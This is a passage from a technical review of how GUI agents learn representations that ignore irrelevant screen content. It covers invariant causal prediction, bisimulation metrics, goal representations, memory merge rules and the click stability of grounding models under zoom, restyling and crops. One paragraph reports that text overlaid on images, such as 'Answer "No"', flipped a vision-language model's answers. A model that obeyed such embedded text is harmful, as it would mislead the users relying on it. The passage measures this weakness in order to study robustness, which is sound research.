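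GIRL also changes how the world model learns, so the DINOv2 features don't account for all of its improvement over DreamerV3. On clean and distracting tasks combined, GIRL scored 0.81 with the features and 0.72 without them, while DreamerV3 scored 0.67. It is less clear whether such features would help with screens. There is no obvious reason why a network that separates a robot from the room behind it would also separate a Buy button from a newsletter banner, since both are in the foreground.

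### Relations that hold on every site

Causal methods look for relations that stay the same when the environment changes. In 2016 Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction, which tests whether each subset of the measured variables has the same relation to the target variable in every environment. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

In a hypothetical example, three shops have 100 buttons each. An agent clicks every button once, and a click succeeds if it puts the product in the cart. Buttons labelled "Buy" succeed 90% of the time because some products are sold out. Other buttons never succeed. Shops A and B usually make their Buy buttons green, while Shop C chooses button colours regardless of the label.

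| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy buttons | 50, of which 40 green | 50, of which 40 green | 20, of which 10 green |
| Other buttons | 50, of which 10 green | 50, of which 10 green | 80, of which 40 green |
| Success if green | 72% | 72% | 18% |
| Success if not green | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Success if labelled "Buy" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Success with another label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

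With data from only A and B, colour passes the test because green means a 72% chance of success in both shops, and the label also passes. No variable appears in every passing subset, so the method returns nothing. This is the right answer because the data can't show which of the two matters.

With shop C included, colour alone fails the test, because green buttons succeed 72% of the time in A and B but 18% in C. Using no variables also fails, because the overall success rate is 45% in A and B but 18% in C. The label passes both alone and together with colour, so it is the only variable that appears in every passing subset. An agent that learned to click green buttons in A and B would do no better than chance in C.

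### From the reward back to its causes

An agent that acts over many steps has to predict more than its next reward. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the search. They first look for the variables that predict the reward, then for the variables that predict the next values of those variables, and stop when they find no new ones.

Their main theorem explains why this is the right set. Let x be an observation made up of k variables, and let S_R be the variables on which the reward depends. Let S be S_R together with all its ancestors, meaning every variable that can affect S_R at a later step, directly or through others. The abstraction φ(x) = [x]_S keeps the variables in S and drops the rest. The theorem states that if φ(x) = φ(y), then for every environment e in the family and every action a,

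R(x, a) = R(y, a) and P_e(G | x, a) = P_e(G | y, a)

where G is any group of observations that φ treats as one. These are the two conditions for a bisimulation relation, and they also hold in environments the agent has never visited.

The reward depends only on variables in S. The next value of each variable in S depends only on the action and on that variable's own causes, which are in S by definition. So S and the action are enough to predict the reward and the next values of S, without the dropped variables. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward. Their velocities must also be in S because they determine the next position and angle.

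This approach keeps information that affects the reward even when the agent can't control it, whereas inverse dynamics can discard such information. If the user wants the laptop by Friday, the reward depends on the delivery date, so the date belongs to S_R even though no click can change it.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Each observation must fully reveal the task state, and variables may influence each other only from one step to the next. Most importantly, the environments must share the task's dynamics and rewards, and differ only in things that don't affect the reward. Shops may differ in their colours and banners, but the Buy button has to do the same thing everywhere. If it adds the laptop to the cart in one shop and opens a page of warranty offers in another, the difference affects the reward and the theorem no longer applies.

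The theorem also assumes that someone knows the right set S. Finding it requires training environments that vary enough to expose every false relation, as shop C did. Search time grows exponentially with the number of variables (20 variables have about a million subsets), and Zhang and colleagues' version handles only linear relations. The search also needs a list of variables, which a screenshot doesn't provide.

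For images, the method instead uses an encoder that splits its output into a part that all environments share and a part specific to each one. A classifier learns to predict the environment from the shared part, while the encoder learns to prevent this. After training with two background colours, the model predicted a running cheetah's movements against new colours better than the alternatives tested. A change of colour is a much milder test than a video background.

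### Too few environments

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, also aims to extend the causal approach to images. It looks for a representation φ and a linear predictor w that solve

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w · φ), where w is the best predictor on top of φ in every environment e

Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e. In the shop example, a representation of the label qualifies, because in every shop the best prediction is 90% for "Buy" and 0% for any other label. A representation of colour doesn't qualify, because the best prediction for green is 72% in shops A and B but 18% in shop C.

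*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that invariant risk minimization can fail when there are too few training environments. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d others have a relation that varies between environments. If the observation is a linear mixture of these features and there are E training environments, the method finds the right predictor when E > d, but otherwise its solution relies on the varying features.

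This is roughly because a weighted sum of the d varying features only needs to have the same relation to the label in each of the E environments to pass the test. That gives E equations for d unknown weights, which can generally be solved if E is no larger than d. With two shops, for instance, some mixture of button colour, font size and banner position will probably predict success equally well in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only varying features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more screens from the same shops wouldn't help. If web pages had 50 varying features, the method would need at least 51 shops.

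Their result for non-linear mixtures is more relevant to screenshots. They construct a predictor that is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one in the training environments and nearly satisfies the method's objective. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary predictor trained without the invariance objective. If the misleading relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The result proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. However, Zhang and colleagues also found the method hard to tune in their cheetah experiment, where its error started high and fell slowly.

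Training a GUI agent across many kinds of disturbance would supply more environments. But according to Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis, those environments would have to cover nearly all of the conditions the agent will meet later, and with that much coverage ordinary training should do about as well.

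## What changes when the instruction decides what is relevant?

The control methods discard content permanently. This is safe for a walker because it is rewarded for walking throughout training and testing. A GUI agent gets a new instruction for each job, so a banner it should ignore in one job may contain the button it has to click in the next.

### Four classes or a million

Suppose a shop page has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the laptop is in stock, whether it arrives by Friday and whether the newsletter banner is open, and each instruction depends on two of them. "Buy the laptop if it is in stock and arrives by Friday" depends on the first two, which have four combinations. An encoder used only for this instruction can sort every page into one of four classes.

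An encoder that doesn't see the instruction can merge two pages only if they call for the same decisions under every instruction the agent might get. If each feature matters to at least one instruction, the encoder has to keep apart any two pages that differ in any feature. That leaves up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, classes. (The number is lower if some combinations never occur.)

Ten instructions are enough to require all 1,048,576 classes if each depends on two new features. Each such instruction multiplies the number of classes by four, so two instructions require 16 classes and five require 1,024.

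The count overstates the problem in one respect, because an encoder doesn't need a million slots. A vector with 20 entries can hold one feature in each. But that vector changes whenever any feature changes, so the encoder doesn't protect the policy from changes in the banner. Real screens also have far more than 20 features, which may not all fit in the vector. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives this limited capacity as a reason to show the encoder the instruction.

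Walsman, Bisk and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument about robots in *Early Fusion for Goal Directed Robotic Vision*. They tested it with a simulated robot that collects requested items from a cluttered table, where an item can be a target in one episode and a distractor in the next. One network combined the request with the image features in its early layers, and it performed about equally well when they shrank it from about 6 million parameters to about 25,000. Networks that first encoded the whole scene and then used the request to pick out parts of it got much worse as they shrank. At the smallest size, one of these reached only half the first network's performance, after twice as much training.

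The small network could manage because it discarded everything the request didn't call for. To check this, Walsman and colleagues froze their trained networks and passed the image features to new final layers given a different request. Most of the networks then failed to collect a single item. In normal use, the early-request network avoids this problem by processing the image again with the new request, but an encoder that discards content without seeing the request can't adjust what it keeps.

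VIBES, the variational bisimulation method, learns what to keep from a single reward function. If that function rewarded laptop purchases, VIBES would need to learn a new representation for a user who wanted the newsletter. Freed and colleagues contrast this with DreamerV4, a large world model that learns from unlabelled video without a particular task. DreamerV4 can serve many tasks, but it has to be much larger and train on much more data. Most GUI agents start from general-purpose vision-language models, so, like DreamerV4, they are already less tied to a single task than VIBES is.

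### Selecting later

Keeping everything does no harm if the later layers use the instruction to select what they need. Invariance then becomes a requirement on the action:

π(φ(x), g) = π(φ(x'), g)

Here φ is the encoder, g is the instruction, and x and x' are two screens that differ only in content irrelevant to g. The representations φ(x) and φ(x') may differ. DreamerV3 came close to this on the robot-arm tasks, where its policy did well even though its representation kept a lot of information about the room.

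Most GUI agents already have this structure. According to *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025), most vision-language models use an image encoder that doesn't receive the user's text. The encoder turns patches of the screenshot into vectors, called image tokens, which enter a language model along with the instruction. The language model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) uses these weights for grounding, by training the attention from the instruction to the screenshot to peak on the target. The peak should be on the Buy button for "buy the laptop" and on the banner for "sign up for the newsletter", although the encoder's output is the same in both cases.

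The order of the input affects where this selection happens. In these language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the question comes after the image, the image tokens can't depend on it. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in existing models. For each order, they measured the cosine similarity between the image tokens and those for the image alone, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The average was 0.91 with the question last, and the small shift came from a general system message placed before the image. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and similarity fell as low as 0.62 for the most affected patches, which had moved towards concepts in the question.

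The models nevertheless answered less accurately when the question came first. Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of the question groups in the NaturalBench benchmark right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Abhinandan and colleagues then blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points with the question last but did not lower it with the question first. In the question-first order, the model had adapted its representation of the image to the question but barely used the question itself when it answered. Repeating the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss.

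Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*. They trained GUI grounding models with each order, and putting the instruction before the screenshot raised click accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points. The two results are compatible if training teaches a model to use an early instruction. Abhinandan and colleagues used existing models without further training, and most such models come with advice to put the image first.

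Even with the screenshot first, so that no image token could depend on the instruction, the grounding model clicked correctly in 81% to 85% of cases on the ScreenSpot-V2 benchmark. So on ordinary screens, most of the accuracy comes from selecting relevant content after the image tokens are computed. The advantage of putting the instruction first was largest, at 4.1 points, on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are tiny parts of high-resolution professional software. Neither study added distractors, so they don't show which order better helps an agent ignore distractors.

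Late selection can also fail completely. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) tested a robot arm on puzzles in which pressing a button changes its colour and the colours of its neighbours. A policy that received the current image stacked with an image of the finished puzzle solved 22% of the smaller puzzles and 65% of the larger ones. A policy that encoded the two images separately solved none. The task requires comparing each button with its counterpart in the goal image, which is presumably much harder after each image has been summarised separately. This may be less of a problem for a vision-language model, because it keeps a token for each patch of the screen instead of compressing the whole screen into one vector.

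An agent may even need sharper distinctions than it has. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained agents from recorded data to reach goals in mazes. For one learning algorithm, they replaced a learned description of the goal with exact shortest-path distances, and average success over five mazes fell from 51% to 48%. They then added 256 fixed wave functions of the agent's own coordinates to its input, which made nearby positions easier to tell apart, and success in a large maze rose from 32% to 84%. The agent already had the information it needed, but failed because it couldn't use that information well in its original form. These agents received coordinates instead of images, so the result may not carry over to screens.

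### What the action needs

If invariance applies to the action, an encoder may discard only what leaves the best action unchanged. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, make this exact for a compressed description Z of the goal G. With S for the state and A for the best action, Z is action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

The left side is the information the full goal adds about the best action once the state and Z are known. If it is above zero, no policy that receives only the state and Z can match the best policy, however much data it trains on.

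A description of a state can predict its value perfectly and still leave out what the agent needs to choose an action. Hyeon and colleagues use the example of an agent on a number line that can step left or right. The value of a state depends only on the distance to the goal, so a description that stores just the distance predicts it perfectly. But from position 5, goals 4 and 6 are both one step away and need opposite actions. The shop page has the same problem if the cart holds two laptops and the user asks for one or three. Each request takes one click, on the minus button for one laptop or the plus button for three. If the two requests are equally likely and the description stores only "one click away", it lacks exactly one bit of information about which button to click, and the agent can only guess.

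The problem also appeared in robot-arm tasks with cubes. Hyeon and colleagues gave two policies perfect intermediate goals so that planning errors couldn't affect the comparison. The policy whose goal description came from predicting values succeeded much less often than the one whose description came from predicting actions. The value network ranked progress towards the goal correctly most of the time, so it didn't cause the gap.

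### Bisimulation over pairs of states and goals

Bisimulation can take the instruction into account if it compares state-goal pairs. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues developed this version, with images as goals, in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Two pairs are equivalent if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent pairs. The reward is 1 when an action reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

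Whether a page feature is relevant then depends on the instruction. In the shop, two pages with different banners can belong to the same group when the goal is to buy a laptop, but to different groups when the goal is to subscribe to a newsletter.

This strict definition compares the same action on both sides, which is awkward for clicks. If the Buy button is at (900, 420) on one page and (900, 500) on the other, the same click has different results and the pairs are not equivalent. The method actually trains on a policy-based distance, which compares each pair under the action the policy would choose there:

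d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(next pair from 1, next pair from 2)

One click on either page's Buy button now earns a reward of 1, so the distance between the pages is 0 wherever the buttons are. This allows for equivariance because the two clicks count as the same behaviour.

The distance also depends on how many steps remain. Suppose a purchase takes one click in one shop and two in another, the task ends at the goal, and γ is 0.9. The agent earns 1 and then nothing in the first shop, and 0 and then 1 in the second, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation, since an extra confirmation page makes two purchases look very different although they do the same thing.

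Worse, the policy-based distance can merge goals that require different actions, because it compares each pair under its own action. Hyeon and colleagues describe this failure. In the example with two laptops in the cart, the requests for one and for three each succeed after one click, so their distance is 0, although one needs the minus button and the other the plus button. The strict definition would separate the two requests, because clicking plus reaches only one of the goals.

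Training uses two encoders. The first, φ(s, g), receives a pair, and its loss pushes the distance between two encoded pairs towards

|r₁ − r₂| + γ ‖φ(s₁', g₁) − φ(s₂', g₂)‖

where s₁' and s₂' are the next states in the recorded data. The second, ψ(s), receives a single state and learns to satisfy

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The difference between the encoded goal and the encoded state then represents what has to change. A policy can take this difference from one scene and apply it in another. For example, a robot shown one drawer closing can try to close a drawer with a different colour and position, without an image of its own scene with the drawer closed.

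Hansen-Estruch and colleagues trained on 50,000 recorded steps from a simulated robot arm, whose demonstrator reached the goal in about 80% of attempts. The scenes had up to four irrelevant objects, and some also had real videos in the background. The arm had to position a drawer or, in a harder environment, either position a drawer or press a button. The percentages of successful attempts were:

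| Method | Drawer | Drawer, with video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| Bisimulation on pairs only, without ψ | 26.9 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 25.5 |
| Image reconstruction | 46.3 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 11.5 |
| CURL | 25.9 | 28.3 | 38.2 | 19.8 |
| Images with no added representation loss | 48.3 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

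When videos were added, goal-conditioned bisimulation lost 16% of its successes in the first environment and 27% in the second. The reconstruction method lost 44% and 78%, although it was the best method in the second environment without video. The version without the separate state encoder ψ also lost little, but it had far fewer successes to begin with. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from comparing pairs, while the state encoder seems to account for most of the performance.

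When the robot received only an example from another scene, it succeeded in 40.3% of attempts without video and 30.3% with it. The best alternatives reached 28.0% and 14.5%. These rates are low for practical use, but they are evidence that a representation can depend on the goal and still leave out much of the background.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that if every state can be a goal, ψ is sufficient for any task whose reward depends only on the state. They present this as an advantage, and for a general-purpose agent it is one. But the counting argument applies here too, because ψ doesn't receive the current goal and so must keep every distinction that any of these tasks needs. Only φ, which receives the goal, can discard the banner for one task and keep it for another.

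### An image is an easier goal than a sentence

These methods represent the goal as a state. After buying a laptop, an agent might see a confirmation page with a new order number, today's date and different recommendations. If the goal is an image of the confirmation page from an earlier purchase, an exact comparison will never give a reward, because the goal includes irrelevant details that have changed.

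Park and colleagues address this by describing a goal by its distance, in steps, from every other state. If a confirmation page is four steps from the home page, two from the product page and one from the cart, its description begins (4, 2, 1). Two images of the same confirmation page with different recommendations are the same distance from every other state, so they get the same description. Park and colleagues prove this invariance and show that the description contains enough information for an optimal policy. Their proof of invariance assumes that the reward does not depend on the irrelevant differences. This is reasonable when the images show the same underlying state, but when an instruction determines what is relevant, identifying the irrelevant differences is the original problem.

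A written instruction doesn't include a screen showing the completed task. Many possible screens could satisfy "Buy the laptop", and the agent sees none of them in advance. There is therefore no goal screen to encode as ψ(g), and no obvious way to subtract the current screen from a sentence. One could train an encoder that takes a screen and a sentence together, and *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) defines a state abstraction with both as inputs.

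Rewards are also harder to get when the goal is a sentence instead of an image. With image goals, a training program can treat a later state in any recording as the goal, since the agent did reach it. Every recording then contains a success, which largely avoids the problem of rare rewards. With sentences, a person or another model has to identify which instruction the recorded clicks fulfilled. Some instructions also restrict the route, such as "buy the laptop without creating an account". The final screen may not show whether the agent complied, so a reward that depends only on the final state can't capture this instruction.

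### When the distractor becomes part of the task

Even with a fixed instruction, content that looks irrelevant may affect the task or respond to the agent. The exogenous block MDP allows only noise that does neither, like the video behind the walker. A pop-up on the shop page can violate this condition in several ways.

If the pop-up covers the Buy button, it intercepts the click, as an incoming call does on a phone. It may also hide the price, so that two different task states produce the same screen, which the block condition rules out. Similarly, in one scene in Walsman and colleagues' kitchen, the robot could reach a requested box of Jello only after removing a banana and a Rubik's cube, neither of which was on its list.

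If the pop-up has a Close button, the noise responds to clicks, as does a lot of ordinary web content. An animated advertisement in the margin, like the walker's video, plays regardless of what the agent does, until the agent clicks it and leaves the shop. Whether the advertisement counts as exogenous therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as on the page.

If the pop-up contains a warning, the reward can depend on it. Suppose the instruction is only "buy the laptop", and the pop-up warns that an identical laptop ordered yesterday is already on its way. Most users would want the agent to stop and ask, but a filter that compared the warning with the instruction might remove it or treat it as an obstacle to close. A fake warning in an advertisement could use nearly the same words, so the agent has to read both before it can know which to ignore.

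The definition of bisimulation still works in these cases. The agent earns a reward after one click if the Buy button is uncovered, but has to close the pop-up first if it is covered. At γ = 0.9, the policy-based distance between the two screens is therefore 1.9, the same as for the shop with an extra confirmation page. An accurate metric would keep the pop-up in the representation. However, the metric is no longer guaranteed to assign a distance of 0 to screens that differ only in what the designer labelled as noise.

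Data augmentation has less protection, because the designer decides which changes to the screen don't matter. Suppose the designer pastes a pop-up onto a training screenshot and keeps the original click as the correct action. If the pop-up blocks the button, the example teaches the agent a useless click. The assumption that a change doesn't matter is probably often wrong on real interfaces. Only one of the four categories of realistic noise in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues is visual, and temporal or behavioural noise can change what a click does.

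### A trial in a GUI agent's memory

*Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies bisimulation directly to a GUI agent without training an encoder. The agent uses Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and keeps its weights frozen. The agent improves only by recording what happened after each click and recalling that evidence when it returns to the same page.

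The memory therefore needs a rule for when two pages are the same. Similar appearance is a poor guide, since two tabs of one widget can look almost identical but respond differently to the same click. If the memory merges them, it can recommend a click that only worked on the other tab.

The new rule compares what each action has led to. For an action a that the agent has tried on both pages s and t, the distance is

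dₐ(s, t) = ⅓ (difference in success + difference in failure + difference in progress) + 0.8 × TV

Each difference is between two recorded frequencies. Progress means reaching a page from which no recorded path leads back. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the next-page distributions equal, counting each group of merged pages as one page. The distance between the two pages is the largest dₐ over their shared actions, and the memory merges the pages if this distance is at most 0.30.

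Suppose clicking the second tab on page A leads to a results page 80% of the time and back to the home page 20% of the time. On page B, the same click leads to those pages 60% and 40% of the time. Only the results page counts as progress, and neither click ends the task. The difference in progress is 0.2, so the first term is 0.2 / 3 = 0.067. TV is also 0.2, which makes the second term 0.16. The total is 0.227, so on this evidence the pages merge.

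Now suppose the agent has also opened a menu on both pages. On page A this always led to the results, and on page B it always led to the home page. The distance for this action is 1/3 + 0.8 = 1.133. Since the largest distance counts, the pages stay separate, however similar they look. Pages also stay separate if the agent has not tried any of the same actions on them, because there is no evidence that they behave alike.

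The memory records an action by the element's type and label. The comparison would rarely be possible with pixel coordinates or temporary element numbers. The memory also replaces a name from the instruction with a placeholder, so clicking "Donetta" in one episode and clicking "Chery" in another count as the same action if each was the name given in that episode's instruction. This gives the memory a form of equivariance that the designers built in by hand.

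Each page has a label that contains the instruction with its specific targets replaced by placeholders, the types of all elements on the page, and which of the targets the agent could act on there. Pages with different labels are infinitely far apart, so the agent can share experience between "buy the laptop" and "buy the phone", but not between "buy the laptop" and "sign up for the newsletter". This avoids the million-class problem by keeping a separate, small set of distinctions for each kind of instruction. However, nothing the agent learns about a shop while buying helps it sign up for the newsletter.

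This procedure differs from full bisimulation because it never splits a group. It first groups pages whose immediate outcomes agree, then recalculates the distances between groups and merges more pages until nothing changes. Two pages with the same label and matching immediate outcomes stay together even if the same click leads to quite different places. The usual algorithm for a bisimulation relation starts with large groups and splits them to separate such pages. The results therefore support comparing pages by the immediate outcomes of actions, but they are weaker evidence for also comparing what happens later, as full bisimulation does.

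Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on ten navigation tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. Each task had 60 episodes. In the first 20, the agent sometimes departed from its preferred action to gather evidence. The last 40 counted towards the score, giving 400 scored episodes for each system.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.723 |
| Same detours, evidence discarded | 0.723 |
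| Merging by an earlier rule based on which pages tend to follow | 0.728 |
| Merging by appearance | 0.708 |
| Merging by the outcomes of actions | 0.782 |

The agent with the new merge rule solved 24 more episodes than the agent without memory, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The agent that merged by appearance did slightly worse than the one without memory, though that difference could be due to chance. The memories differ only in their merge rule, so neither the detours nor remembering itself explains the gain.

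The better rule also merged more, shrinking the number of distinct pages about fivefold, compared with about twofold for merging by appearance. The appearance rule therefore did worse despite merging less, because it merged the wrong pages. In one task the agent had to find a link hidden in one of several tabs. Without memory it alternated between two tabs until it ran out of steps. With the new memory it made the same first five clicks, then tried another tab once the recorded failures outweighed its preference.

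Before the run, Zhang and colleagues predicted that the gain would come from tasks with interchangeable containers such as tabs and menus. It did. Performance on those tasks improved by 7.5 points, and no outcomes changed on the others. One menu task got worse, for reasons they couldn't identify.

The evidence is still narrow because it comes from one random seed and one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The confidence interval also treats the episodes as independent, but the 40 scored episodes of a task all rely on the same memory, so a lucky detour early on can help all of them. With ten tasks, the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows.

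The experiment also tested whether an agent can recognise a state, without adding irrelevant content to the pages. The rule would probably handle some distractors well. A new picture in the newsletter banner changes neither the label nor the outcome of clicking Buy, so the memory could still use its old evidence. But if the banner appears on a page that didn't have one before, its Sign up button adds an element to the page's label. The memory then treats the page as new and retrieves nothing from purchases made before the banner appeared, even though the Buy button works as before.

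## Does training on altered screenshots make GUI models more stable?

SVEA trains control agents on altered images so that they learn to ignore the alterations. Developers can do the same with screenshots, and GUI models seem to need it, because even trivial changes can move their clicks. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small targets in professional software. The border moved the predicted click of one model, GTA1-7B, by 193 pixels on average.

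The border changed whether the click was correct in about 15% of cases. A correct click became wrong in 7.3% and a wrong click became correct in 7.8%, so average accuracy barely changed. The model was right on 49.8% of the original screenshots, but it hit 57.5% of the targets in at least one of the two versions. Both clicks landed inside the same small target in about 42% of cases, so the average distance of 193 pixels between clicks must come largely from big shifts in the other cases. The clicks were least stable on high-resolution screenshots and small targets.

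General vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked models about pictures, then altered each picture by shifting, padding, rescaling or slightly rotating it, or by writing text such as 'Answer "No"' across it. On one benchmark, a single alteration changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 7% of the time, but 36% of the pictures had at least one alteration that changed it. With GPT-4o, now an old model, sideways shifts of at most 16 pixels changed the answer for 19% of pictures, and overlaid text changed it for 92%. Answers that stayed the same under every alteration were much more likely to be correct.

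### Voting across several views

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called MVP, needs no training. It combines the model's predictions from several views of the same screen:

1. The model predicts a click on the full screenshot. The program records how much attention the comma between the two coordinates pays to each patch of the image.
2. It cuts out a region of 1280 by 720 pixels around each of the 100 patches with the most attention. It keeps the regions that contain most of these patches (four regions for GTA1-7B) and doubles their size.
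3. The model predicts a click in each region, and the program converts it to a position on the full screenshot.
4. The program groups clicks that lie within 14 pixels of a shared centre and returns the centre of the largest group.

Suppose three of five clicks land near the Buy button, at (900, 420), (903, 418) and (898, 423), while the other two land at (1100, 90) and (310, 700). The largest group gives (900, 420), which is right. The average of all five is (822, 410), which probably misses the button. Averaging did worse than a single click on ScreenSpot-Pro:

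| How GTA1-7B's click is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One click on the full screenshot | 49.8% |
| Average over the views | 46.6% |
| One view at random | 55.7% |
| Largest group, using screenshots with borders | 57.3% |
| Largest group, using regions at original size | 59.1% |
| Largest group, using enlarged regions | 61.7% |

Picking a view at random, without voting, produces about half of the improvement (5.9 of 11.9 points), presumably because the target is easier to see in an enlarged region. The screenshots with borders don't enlarge the target, so their gain of 7.5 points is better evidence that voting corrects unstable clicks.

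The other three models gained between 10.3 and 18.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. On OSWorld-G, whose screenshots have lower resolution, all four models gained between 0.3 and 4.9 points.

Voting works if the wrong clicks scatter, but a distractor can draw them to the same place. If the model mistakes the banner's Sign up button for the target in three of five views, the vote selects that button. Zhang and colleagues found that clicks from different views tend to gather around a few fixed positions. With ten views, at least one click was right for 73.0% of the targets, but the largest group was right for only 60.6%, slightly fewer than with four views. Voting also leaves the model itself as unstable as before and requires several predictions for each click.

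### Zoom, restyling and wording

To find out which changes cause errors, Wang and colleagues varied both the page and the instruction. They used four versions of each of 390 web screens: the original, one with a random visual theme and button order, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. They paired each version with a direct instruction that named the target, such as "click the Submit button", and a relational one that located it by a neighbour, such as "click the button above Email".

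They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds extensive supervised training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B adds GRPO on top of that, with a reward for clicking inside the target. Each model answered both with and without written reasoning, and the figures below average the two.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
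|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Zooming out lowers scores by 3 to 8 points, while relational wording lowers them by 27 to 56. Zooming out shrinks and shifts everything on the screen but leaves the task unchanged. The relational instruction makes the task harder on the same screen, because the model has to find "Email", work out what is above it, and click there instead of on "Email". Wang and colleagues saw models click on text that matched the instruction without checking that it was the right element. The large loss is therefore mainly a failure to use relevant content, and better filtering of irrelevant content wouldn't fix it.

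Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5-7B's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points, so the model could extract some of the missing information from the image. GTA1-7B did worse on both kinds of instruction with reasoning, but it was still the best of the three models on relational ones. This suggests reinforcement learning helps with spatial relations, although GTA1-7B's training data also differed.

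Restyling the page flipped almost as many outcomes as zooming, but did much less damage overall. Each change gives 4,680 pairs of predictions across the three models:

| Change | Outcomes flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | 14.9% | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| 70% zoom | 15.5% | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |

Restyling changes colours and reorders buttons at random, so it probably makes some targets easier to find and others harder. Zoom makes every target smaller, so most of its flips turn correct answers into wrong ones. The models were right on about 69% of the original screens, so restyling had more than twice as many correct answers to flip as wrong ones. Since the two kinds of flip were nearly equal in number, a wrong answer must have been about twice as likely to flip as a correct one. This agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found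 that unstable answers are more often wrong.

### Fine-tuning on altered pages

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages. They used supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation at rank 8, which trains only 0.042% of the model's parameters.

| Training data | Accuracy on original pages | Loss from zoom, direct | Loss from zoom, relational | Flip rate from restyling, direct |
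|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points | 11.2% |
| 6,500 altered pages | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points | 14.1% |
| 25,000 mostly altered pages, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points | 13.8% |
| 25,000 mostly altered pages, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points | 15.6% |
| 25,000 ordinary examples | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points | 13.8% |

Nothing in the table improved noticeably. The model remained as sensitive to zoom as before, even though its training pages included zoomed ones. Under direct instructions, its answers became less stable when the page changed style. The fall from 63.3% to 63.1% is only about three predictions out of 1,560, but the fall to 61.4% is about 30. Scaling up to 25,000 pages also lowered the model's score on desktop tasks in the standard benchmark ScreenSpot-v2 by about 6 points.

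Repetition may have done more harm than the amount of data, although Wang and colleagues conclude that more data amplifies the damage. One pass over the larger dataset lowered accuracy on the original pages by only 0.4 points, while three passes lowered it by 1.9. Altered pages may not be the main problem either, because ordinary examples from other datasets lowered accuracy just as much. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training recipe caused the drop.

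One weakness of that recipe is that it treats each altered page as a separate example, so the objective never compares the model's answers on two versions of the same page. Supervised training on coordinates also penalises clicks away from the recorded point, even when they land on the same button and would work equally well.

### Crops that move the answer

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, got better results with cropped screenshots and reinforcement learning. Their method, VISTA, cuts several overlapping views from one screenshot. Each view normally keeps 90% of the width and height, at a random position that includes the whole target. The program then recalculates where the target is:

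x' = 1000 (x − l) / w  and  y' = 1000 (y − t) / h

Here (l, t) is the crop's top left corner, w and h are its width and height, and the model gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels with the Buy button at (900, 420), the correct answers would be:

| View | Top left corner | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full screenshot | (0, 0) | (469, 389) |
| First crop | (100, 50) | (463, 381) |
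| Second crop | (0, 108) | (521, 321) |

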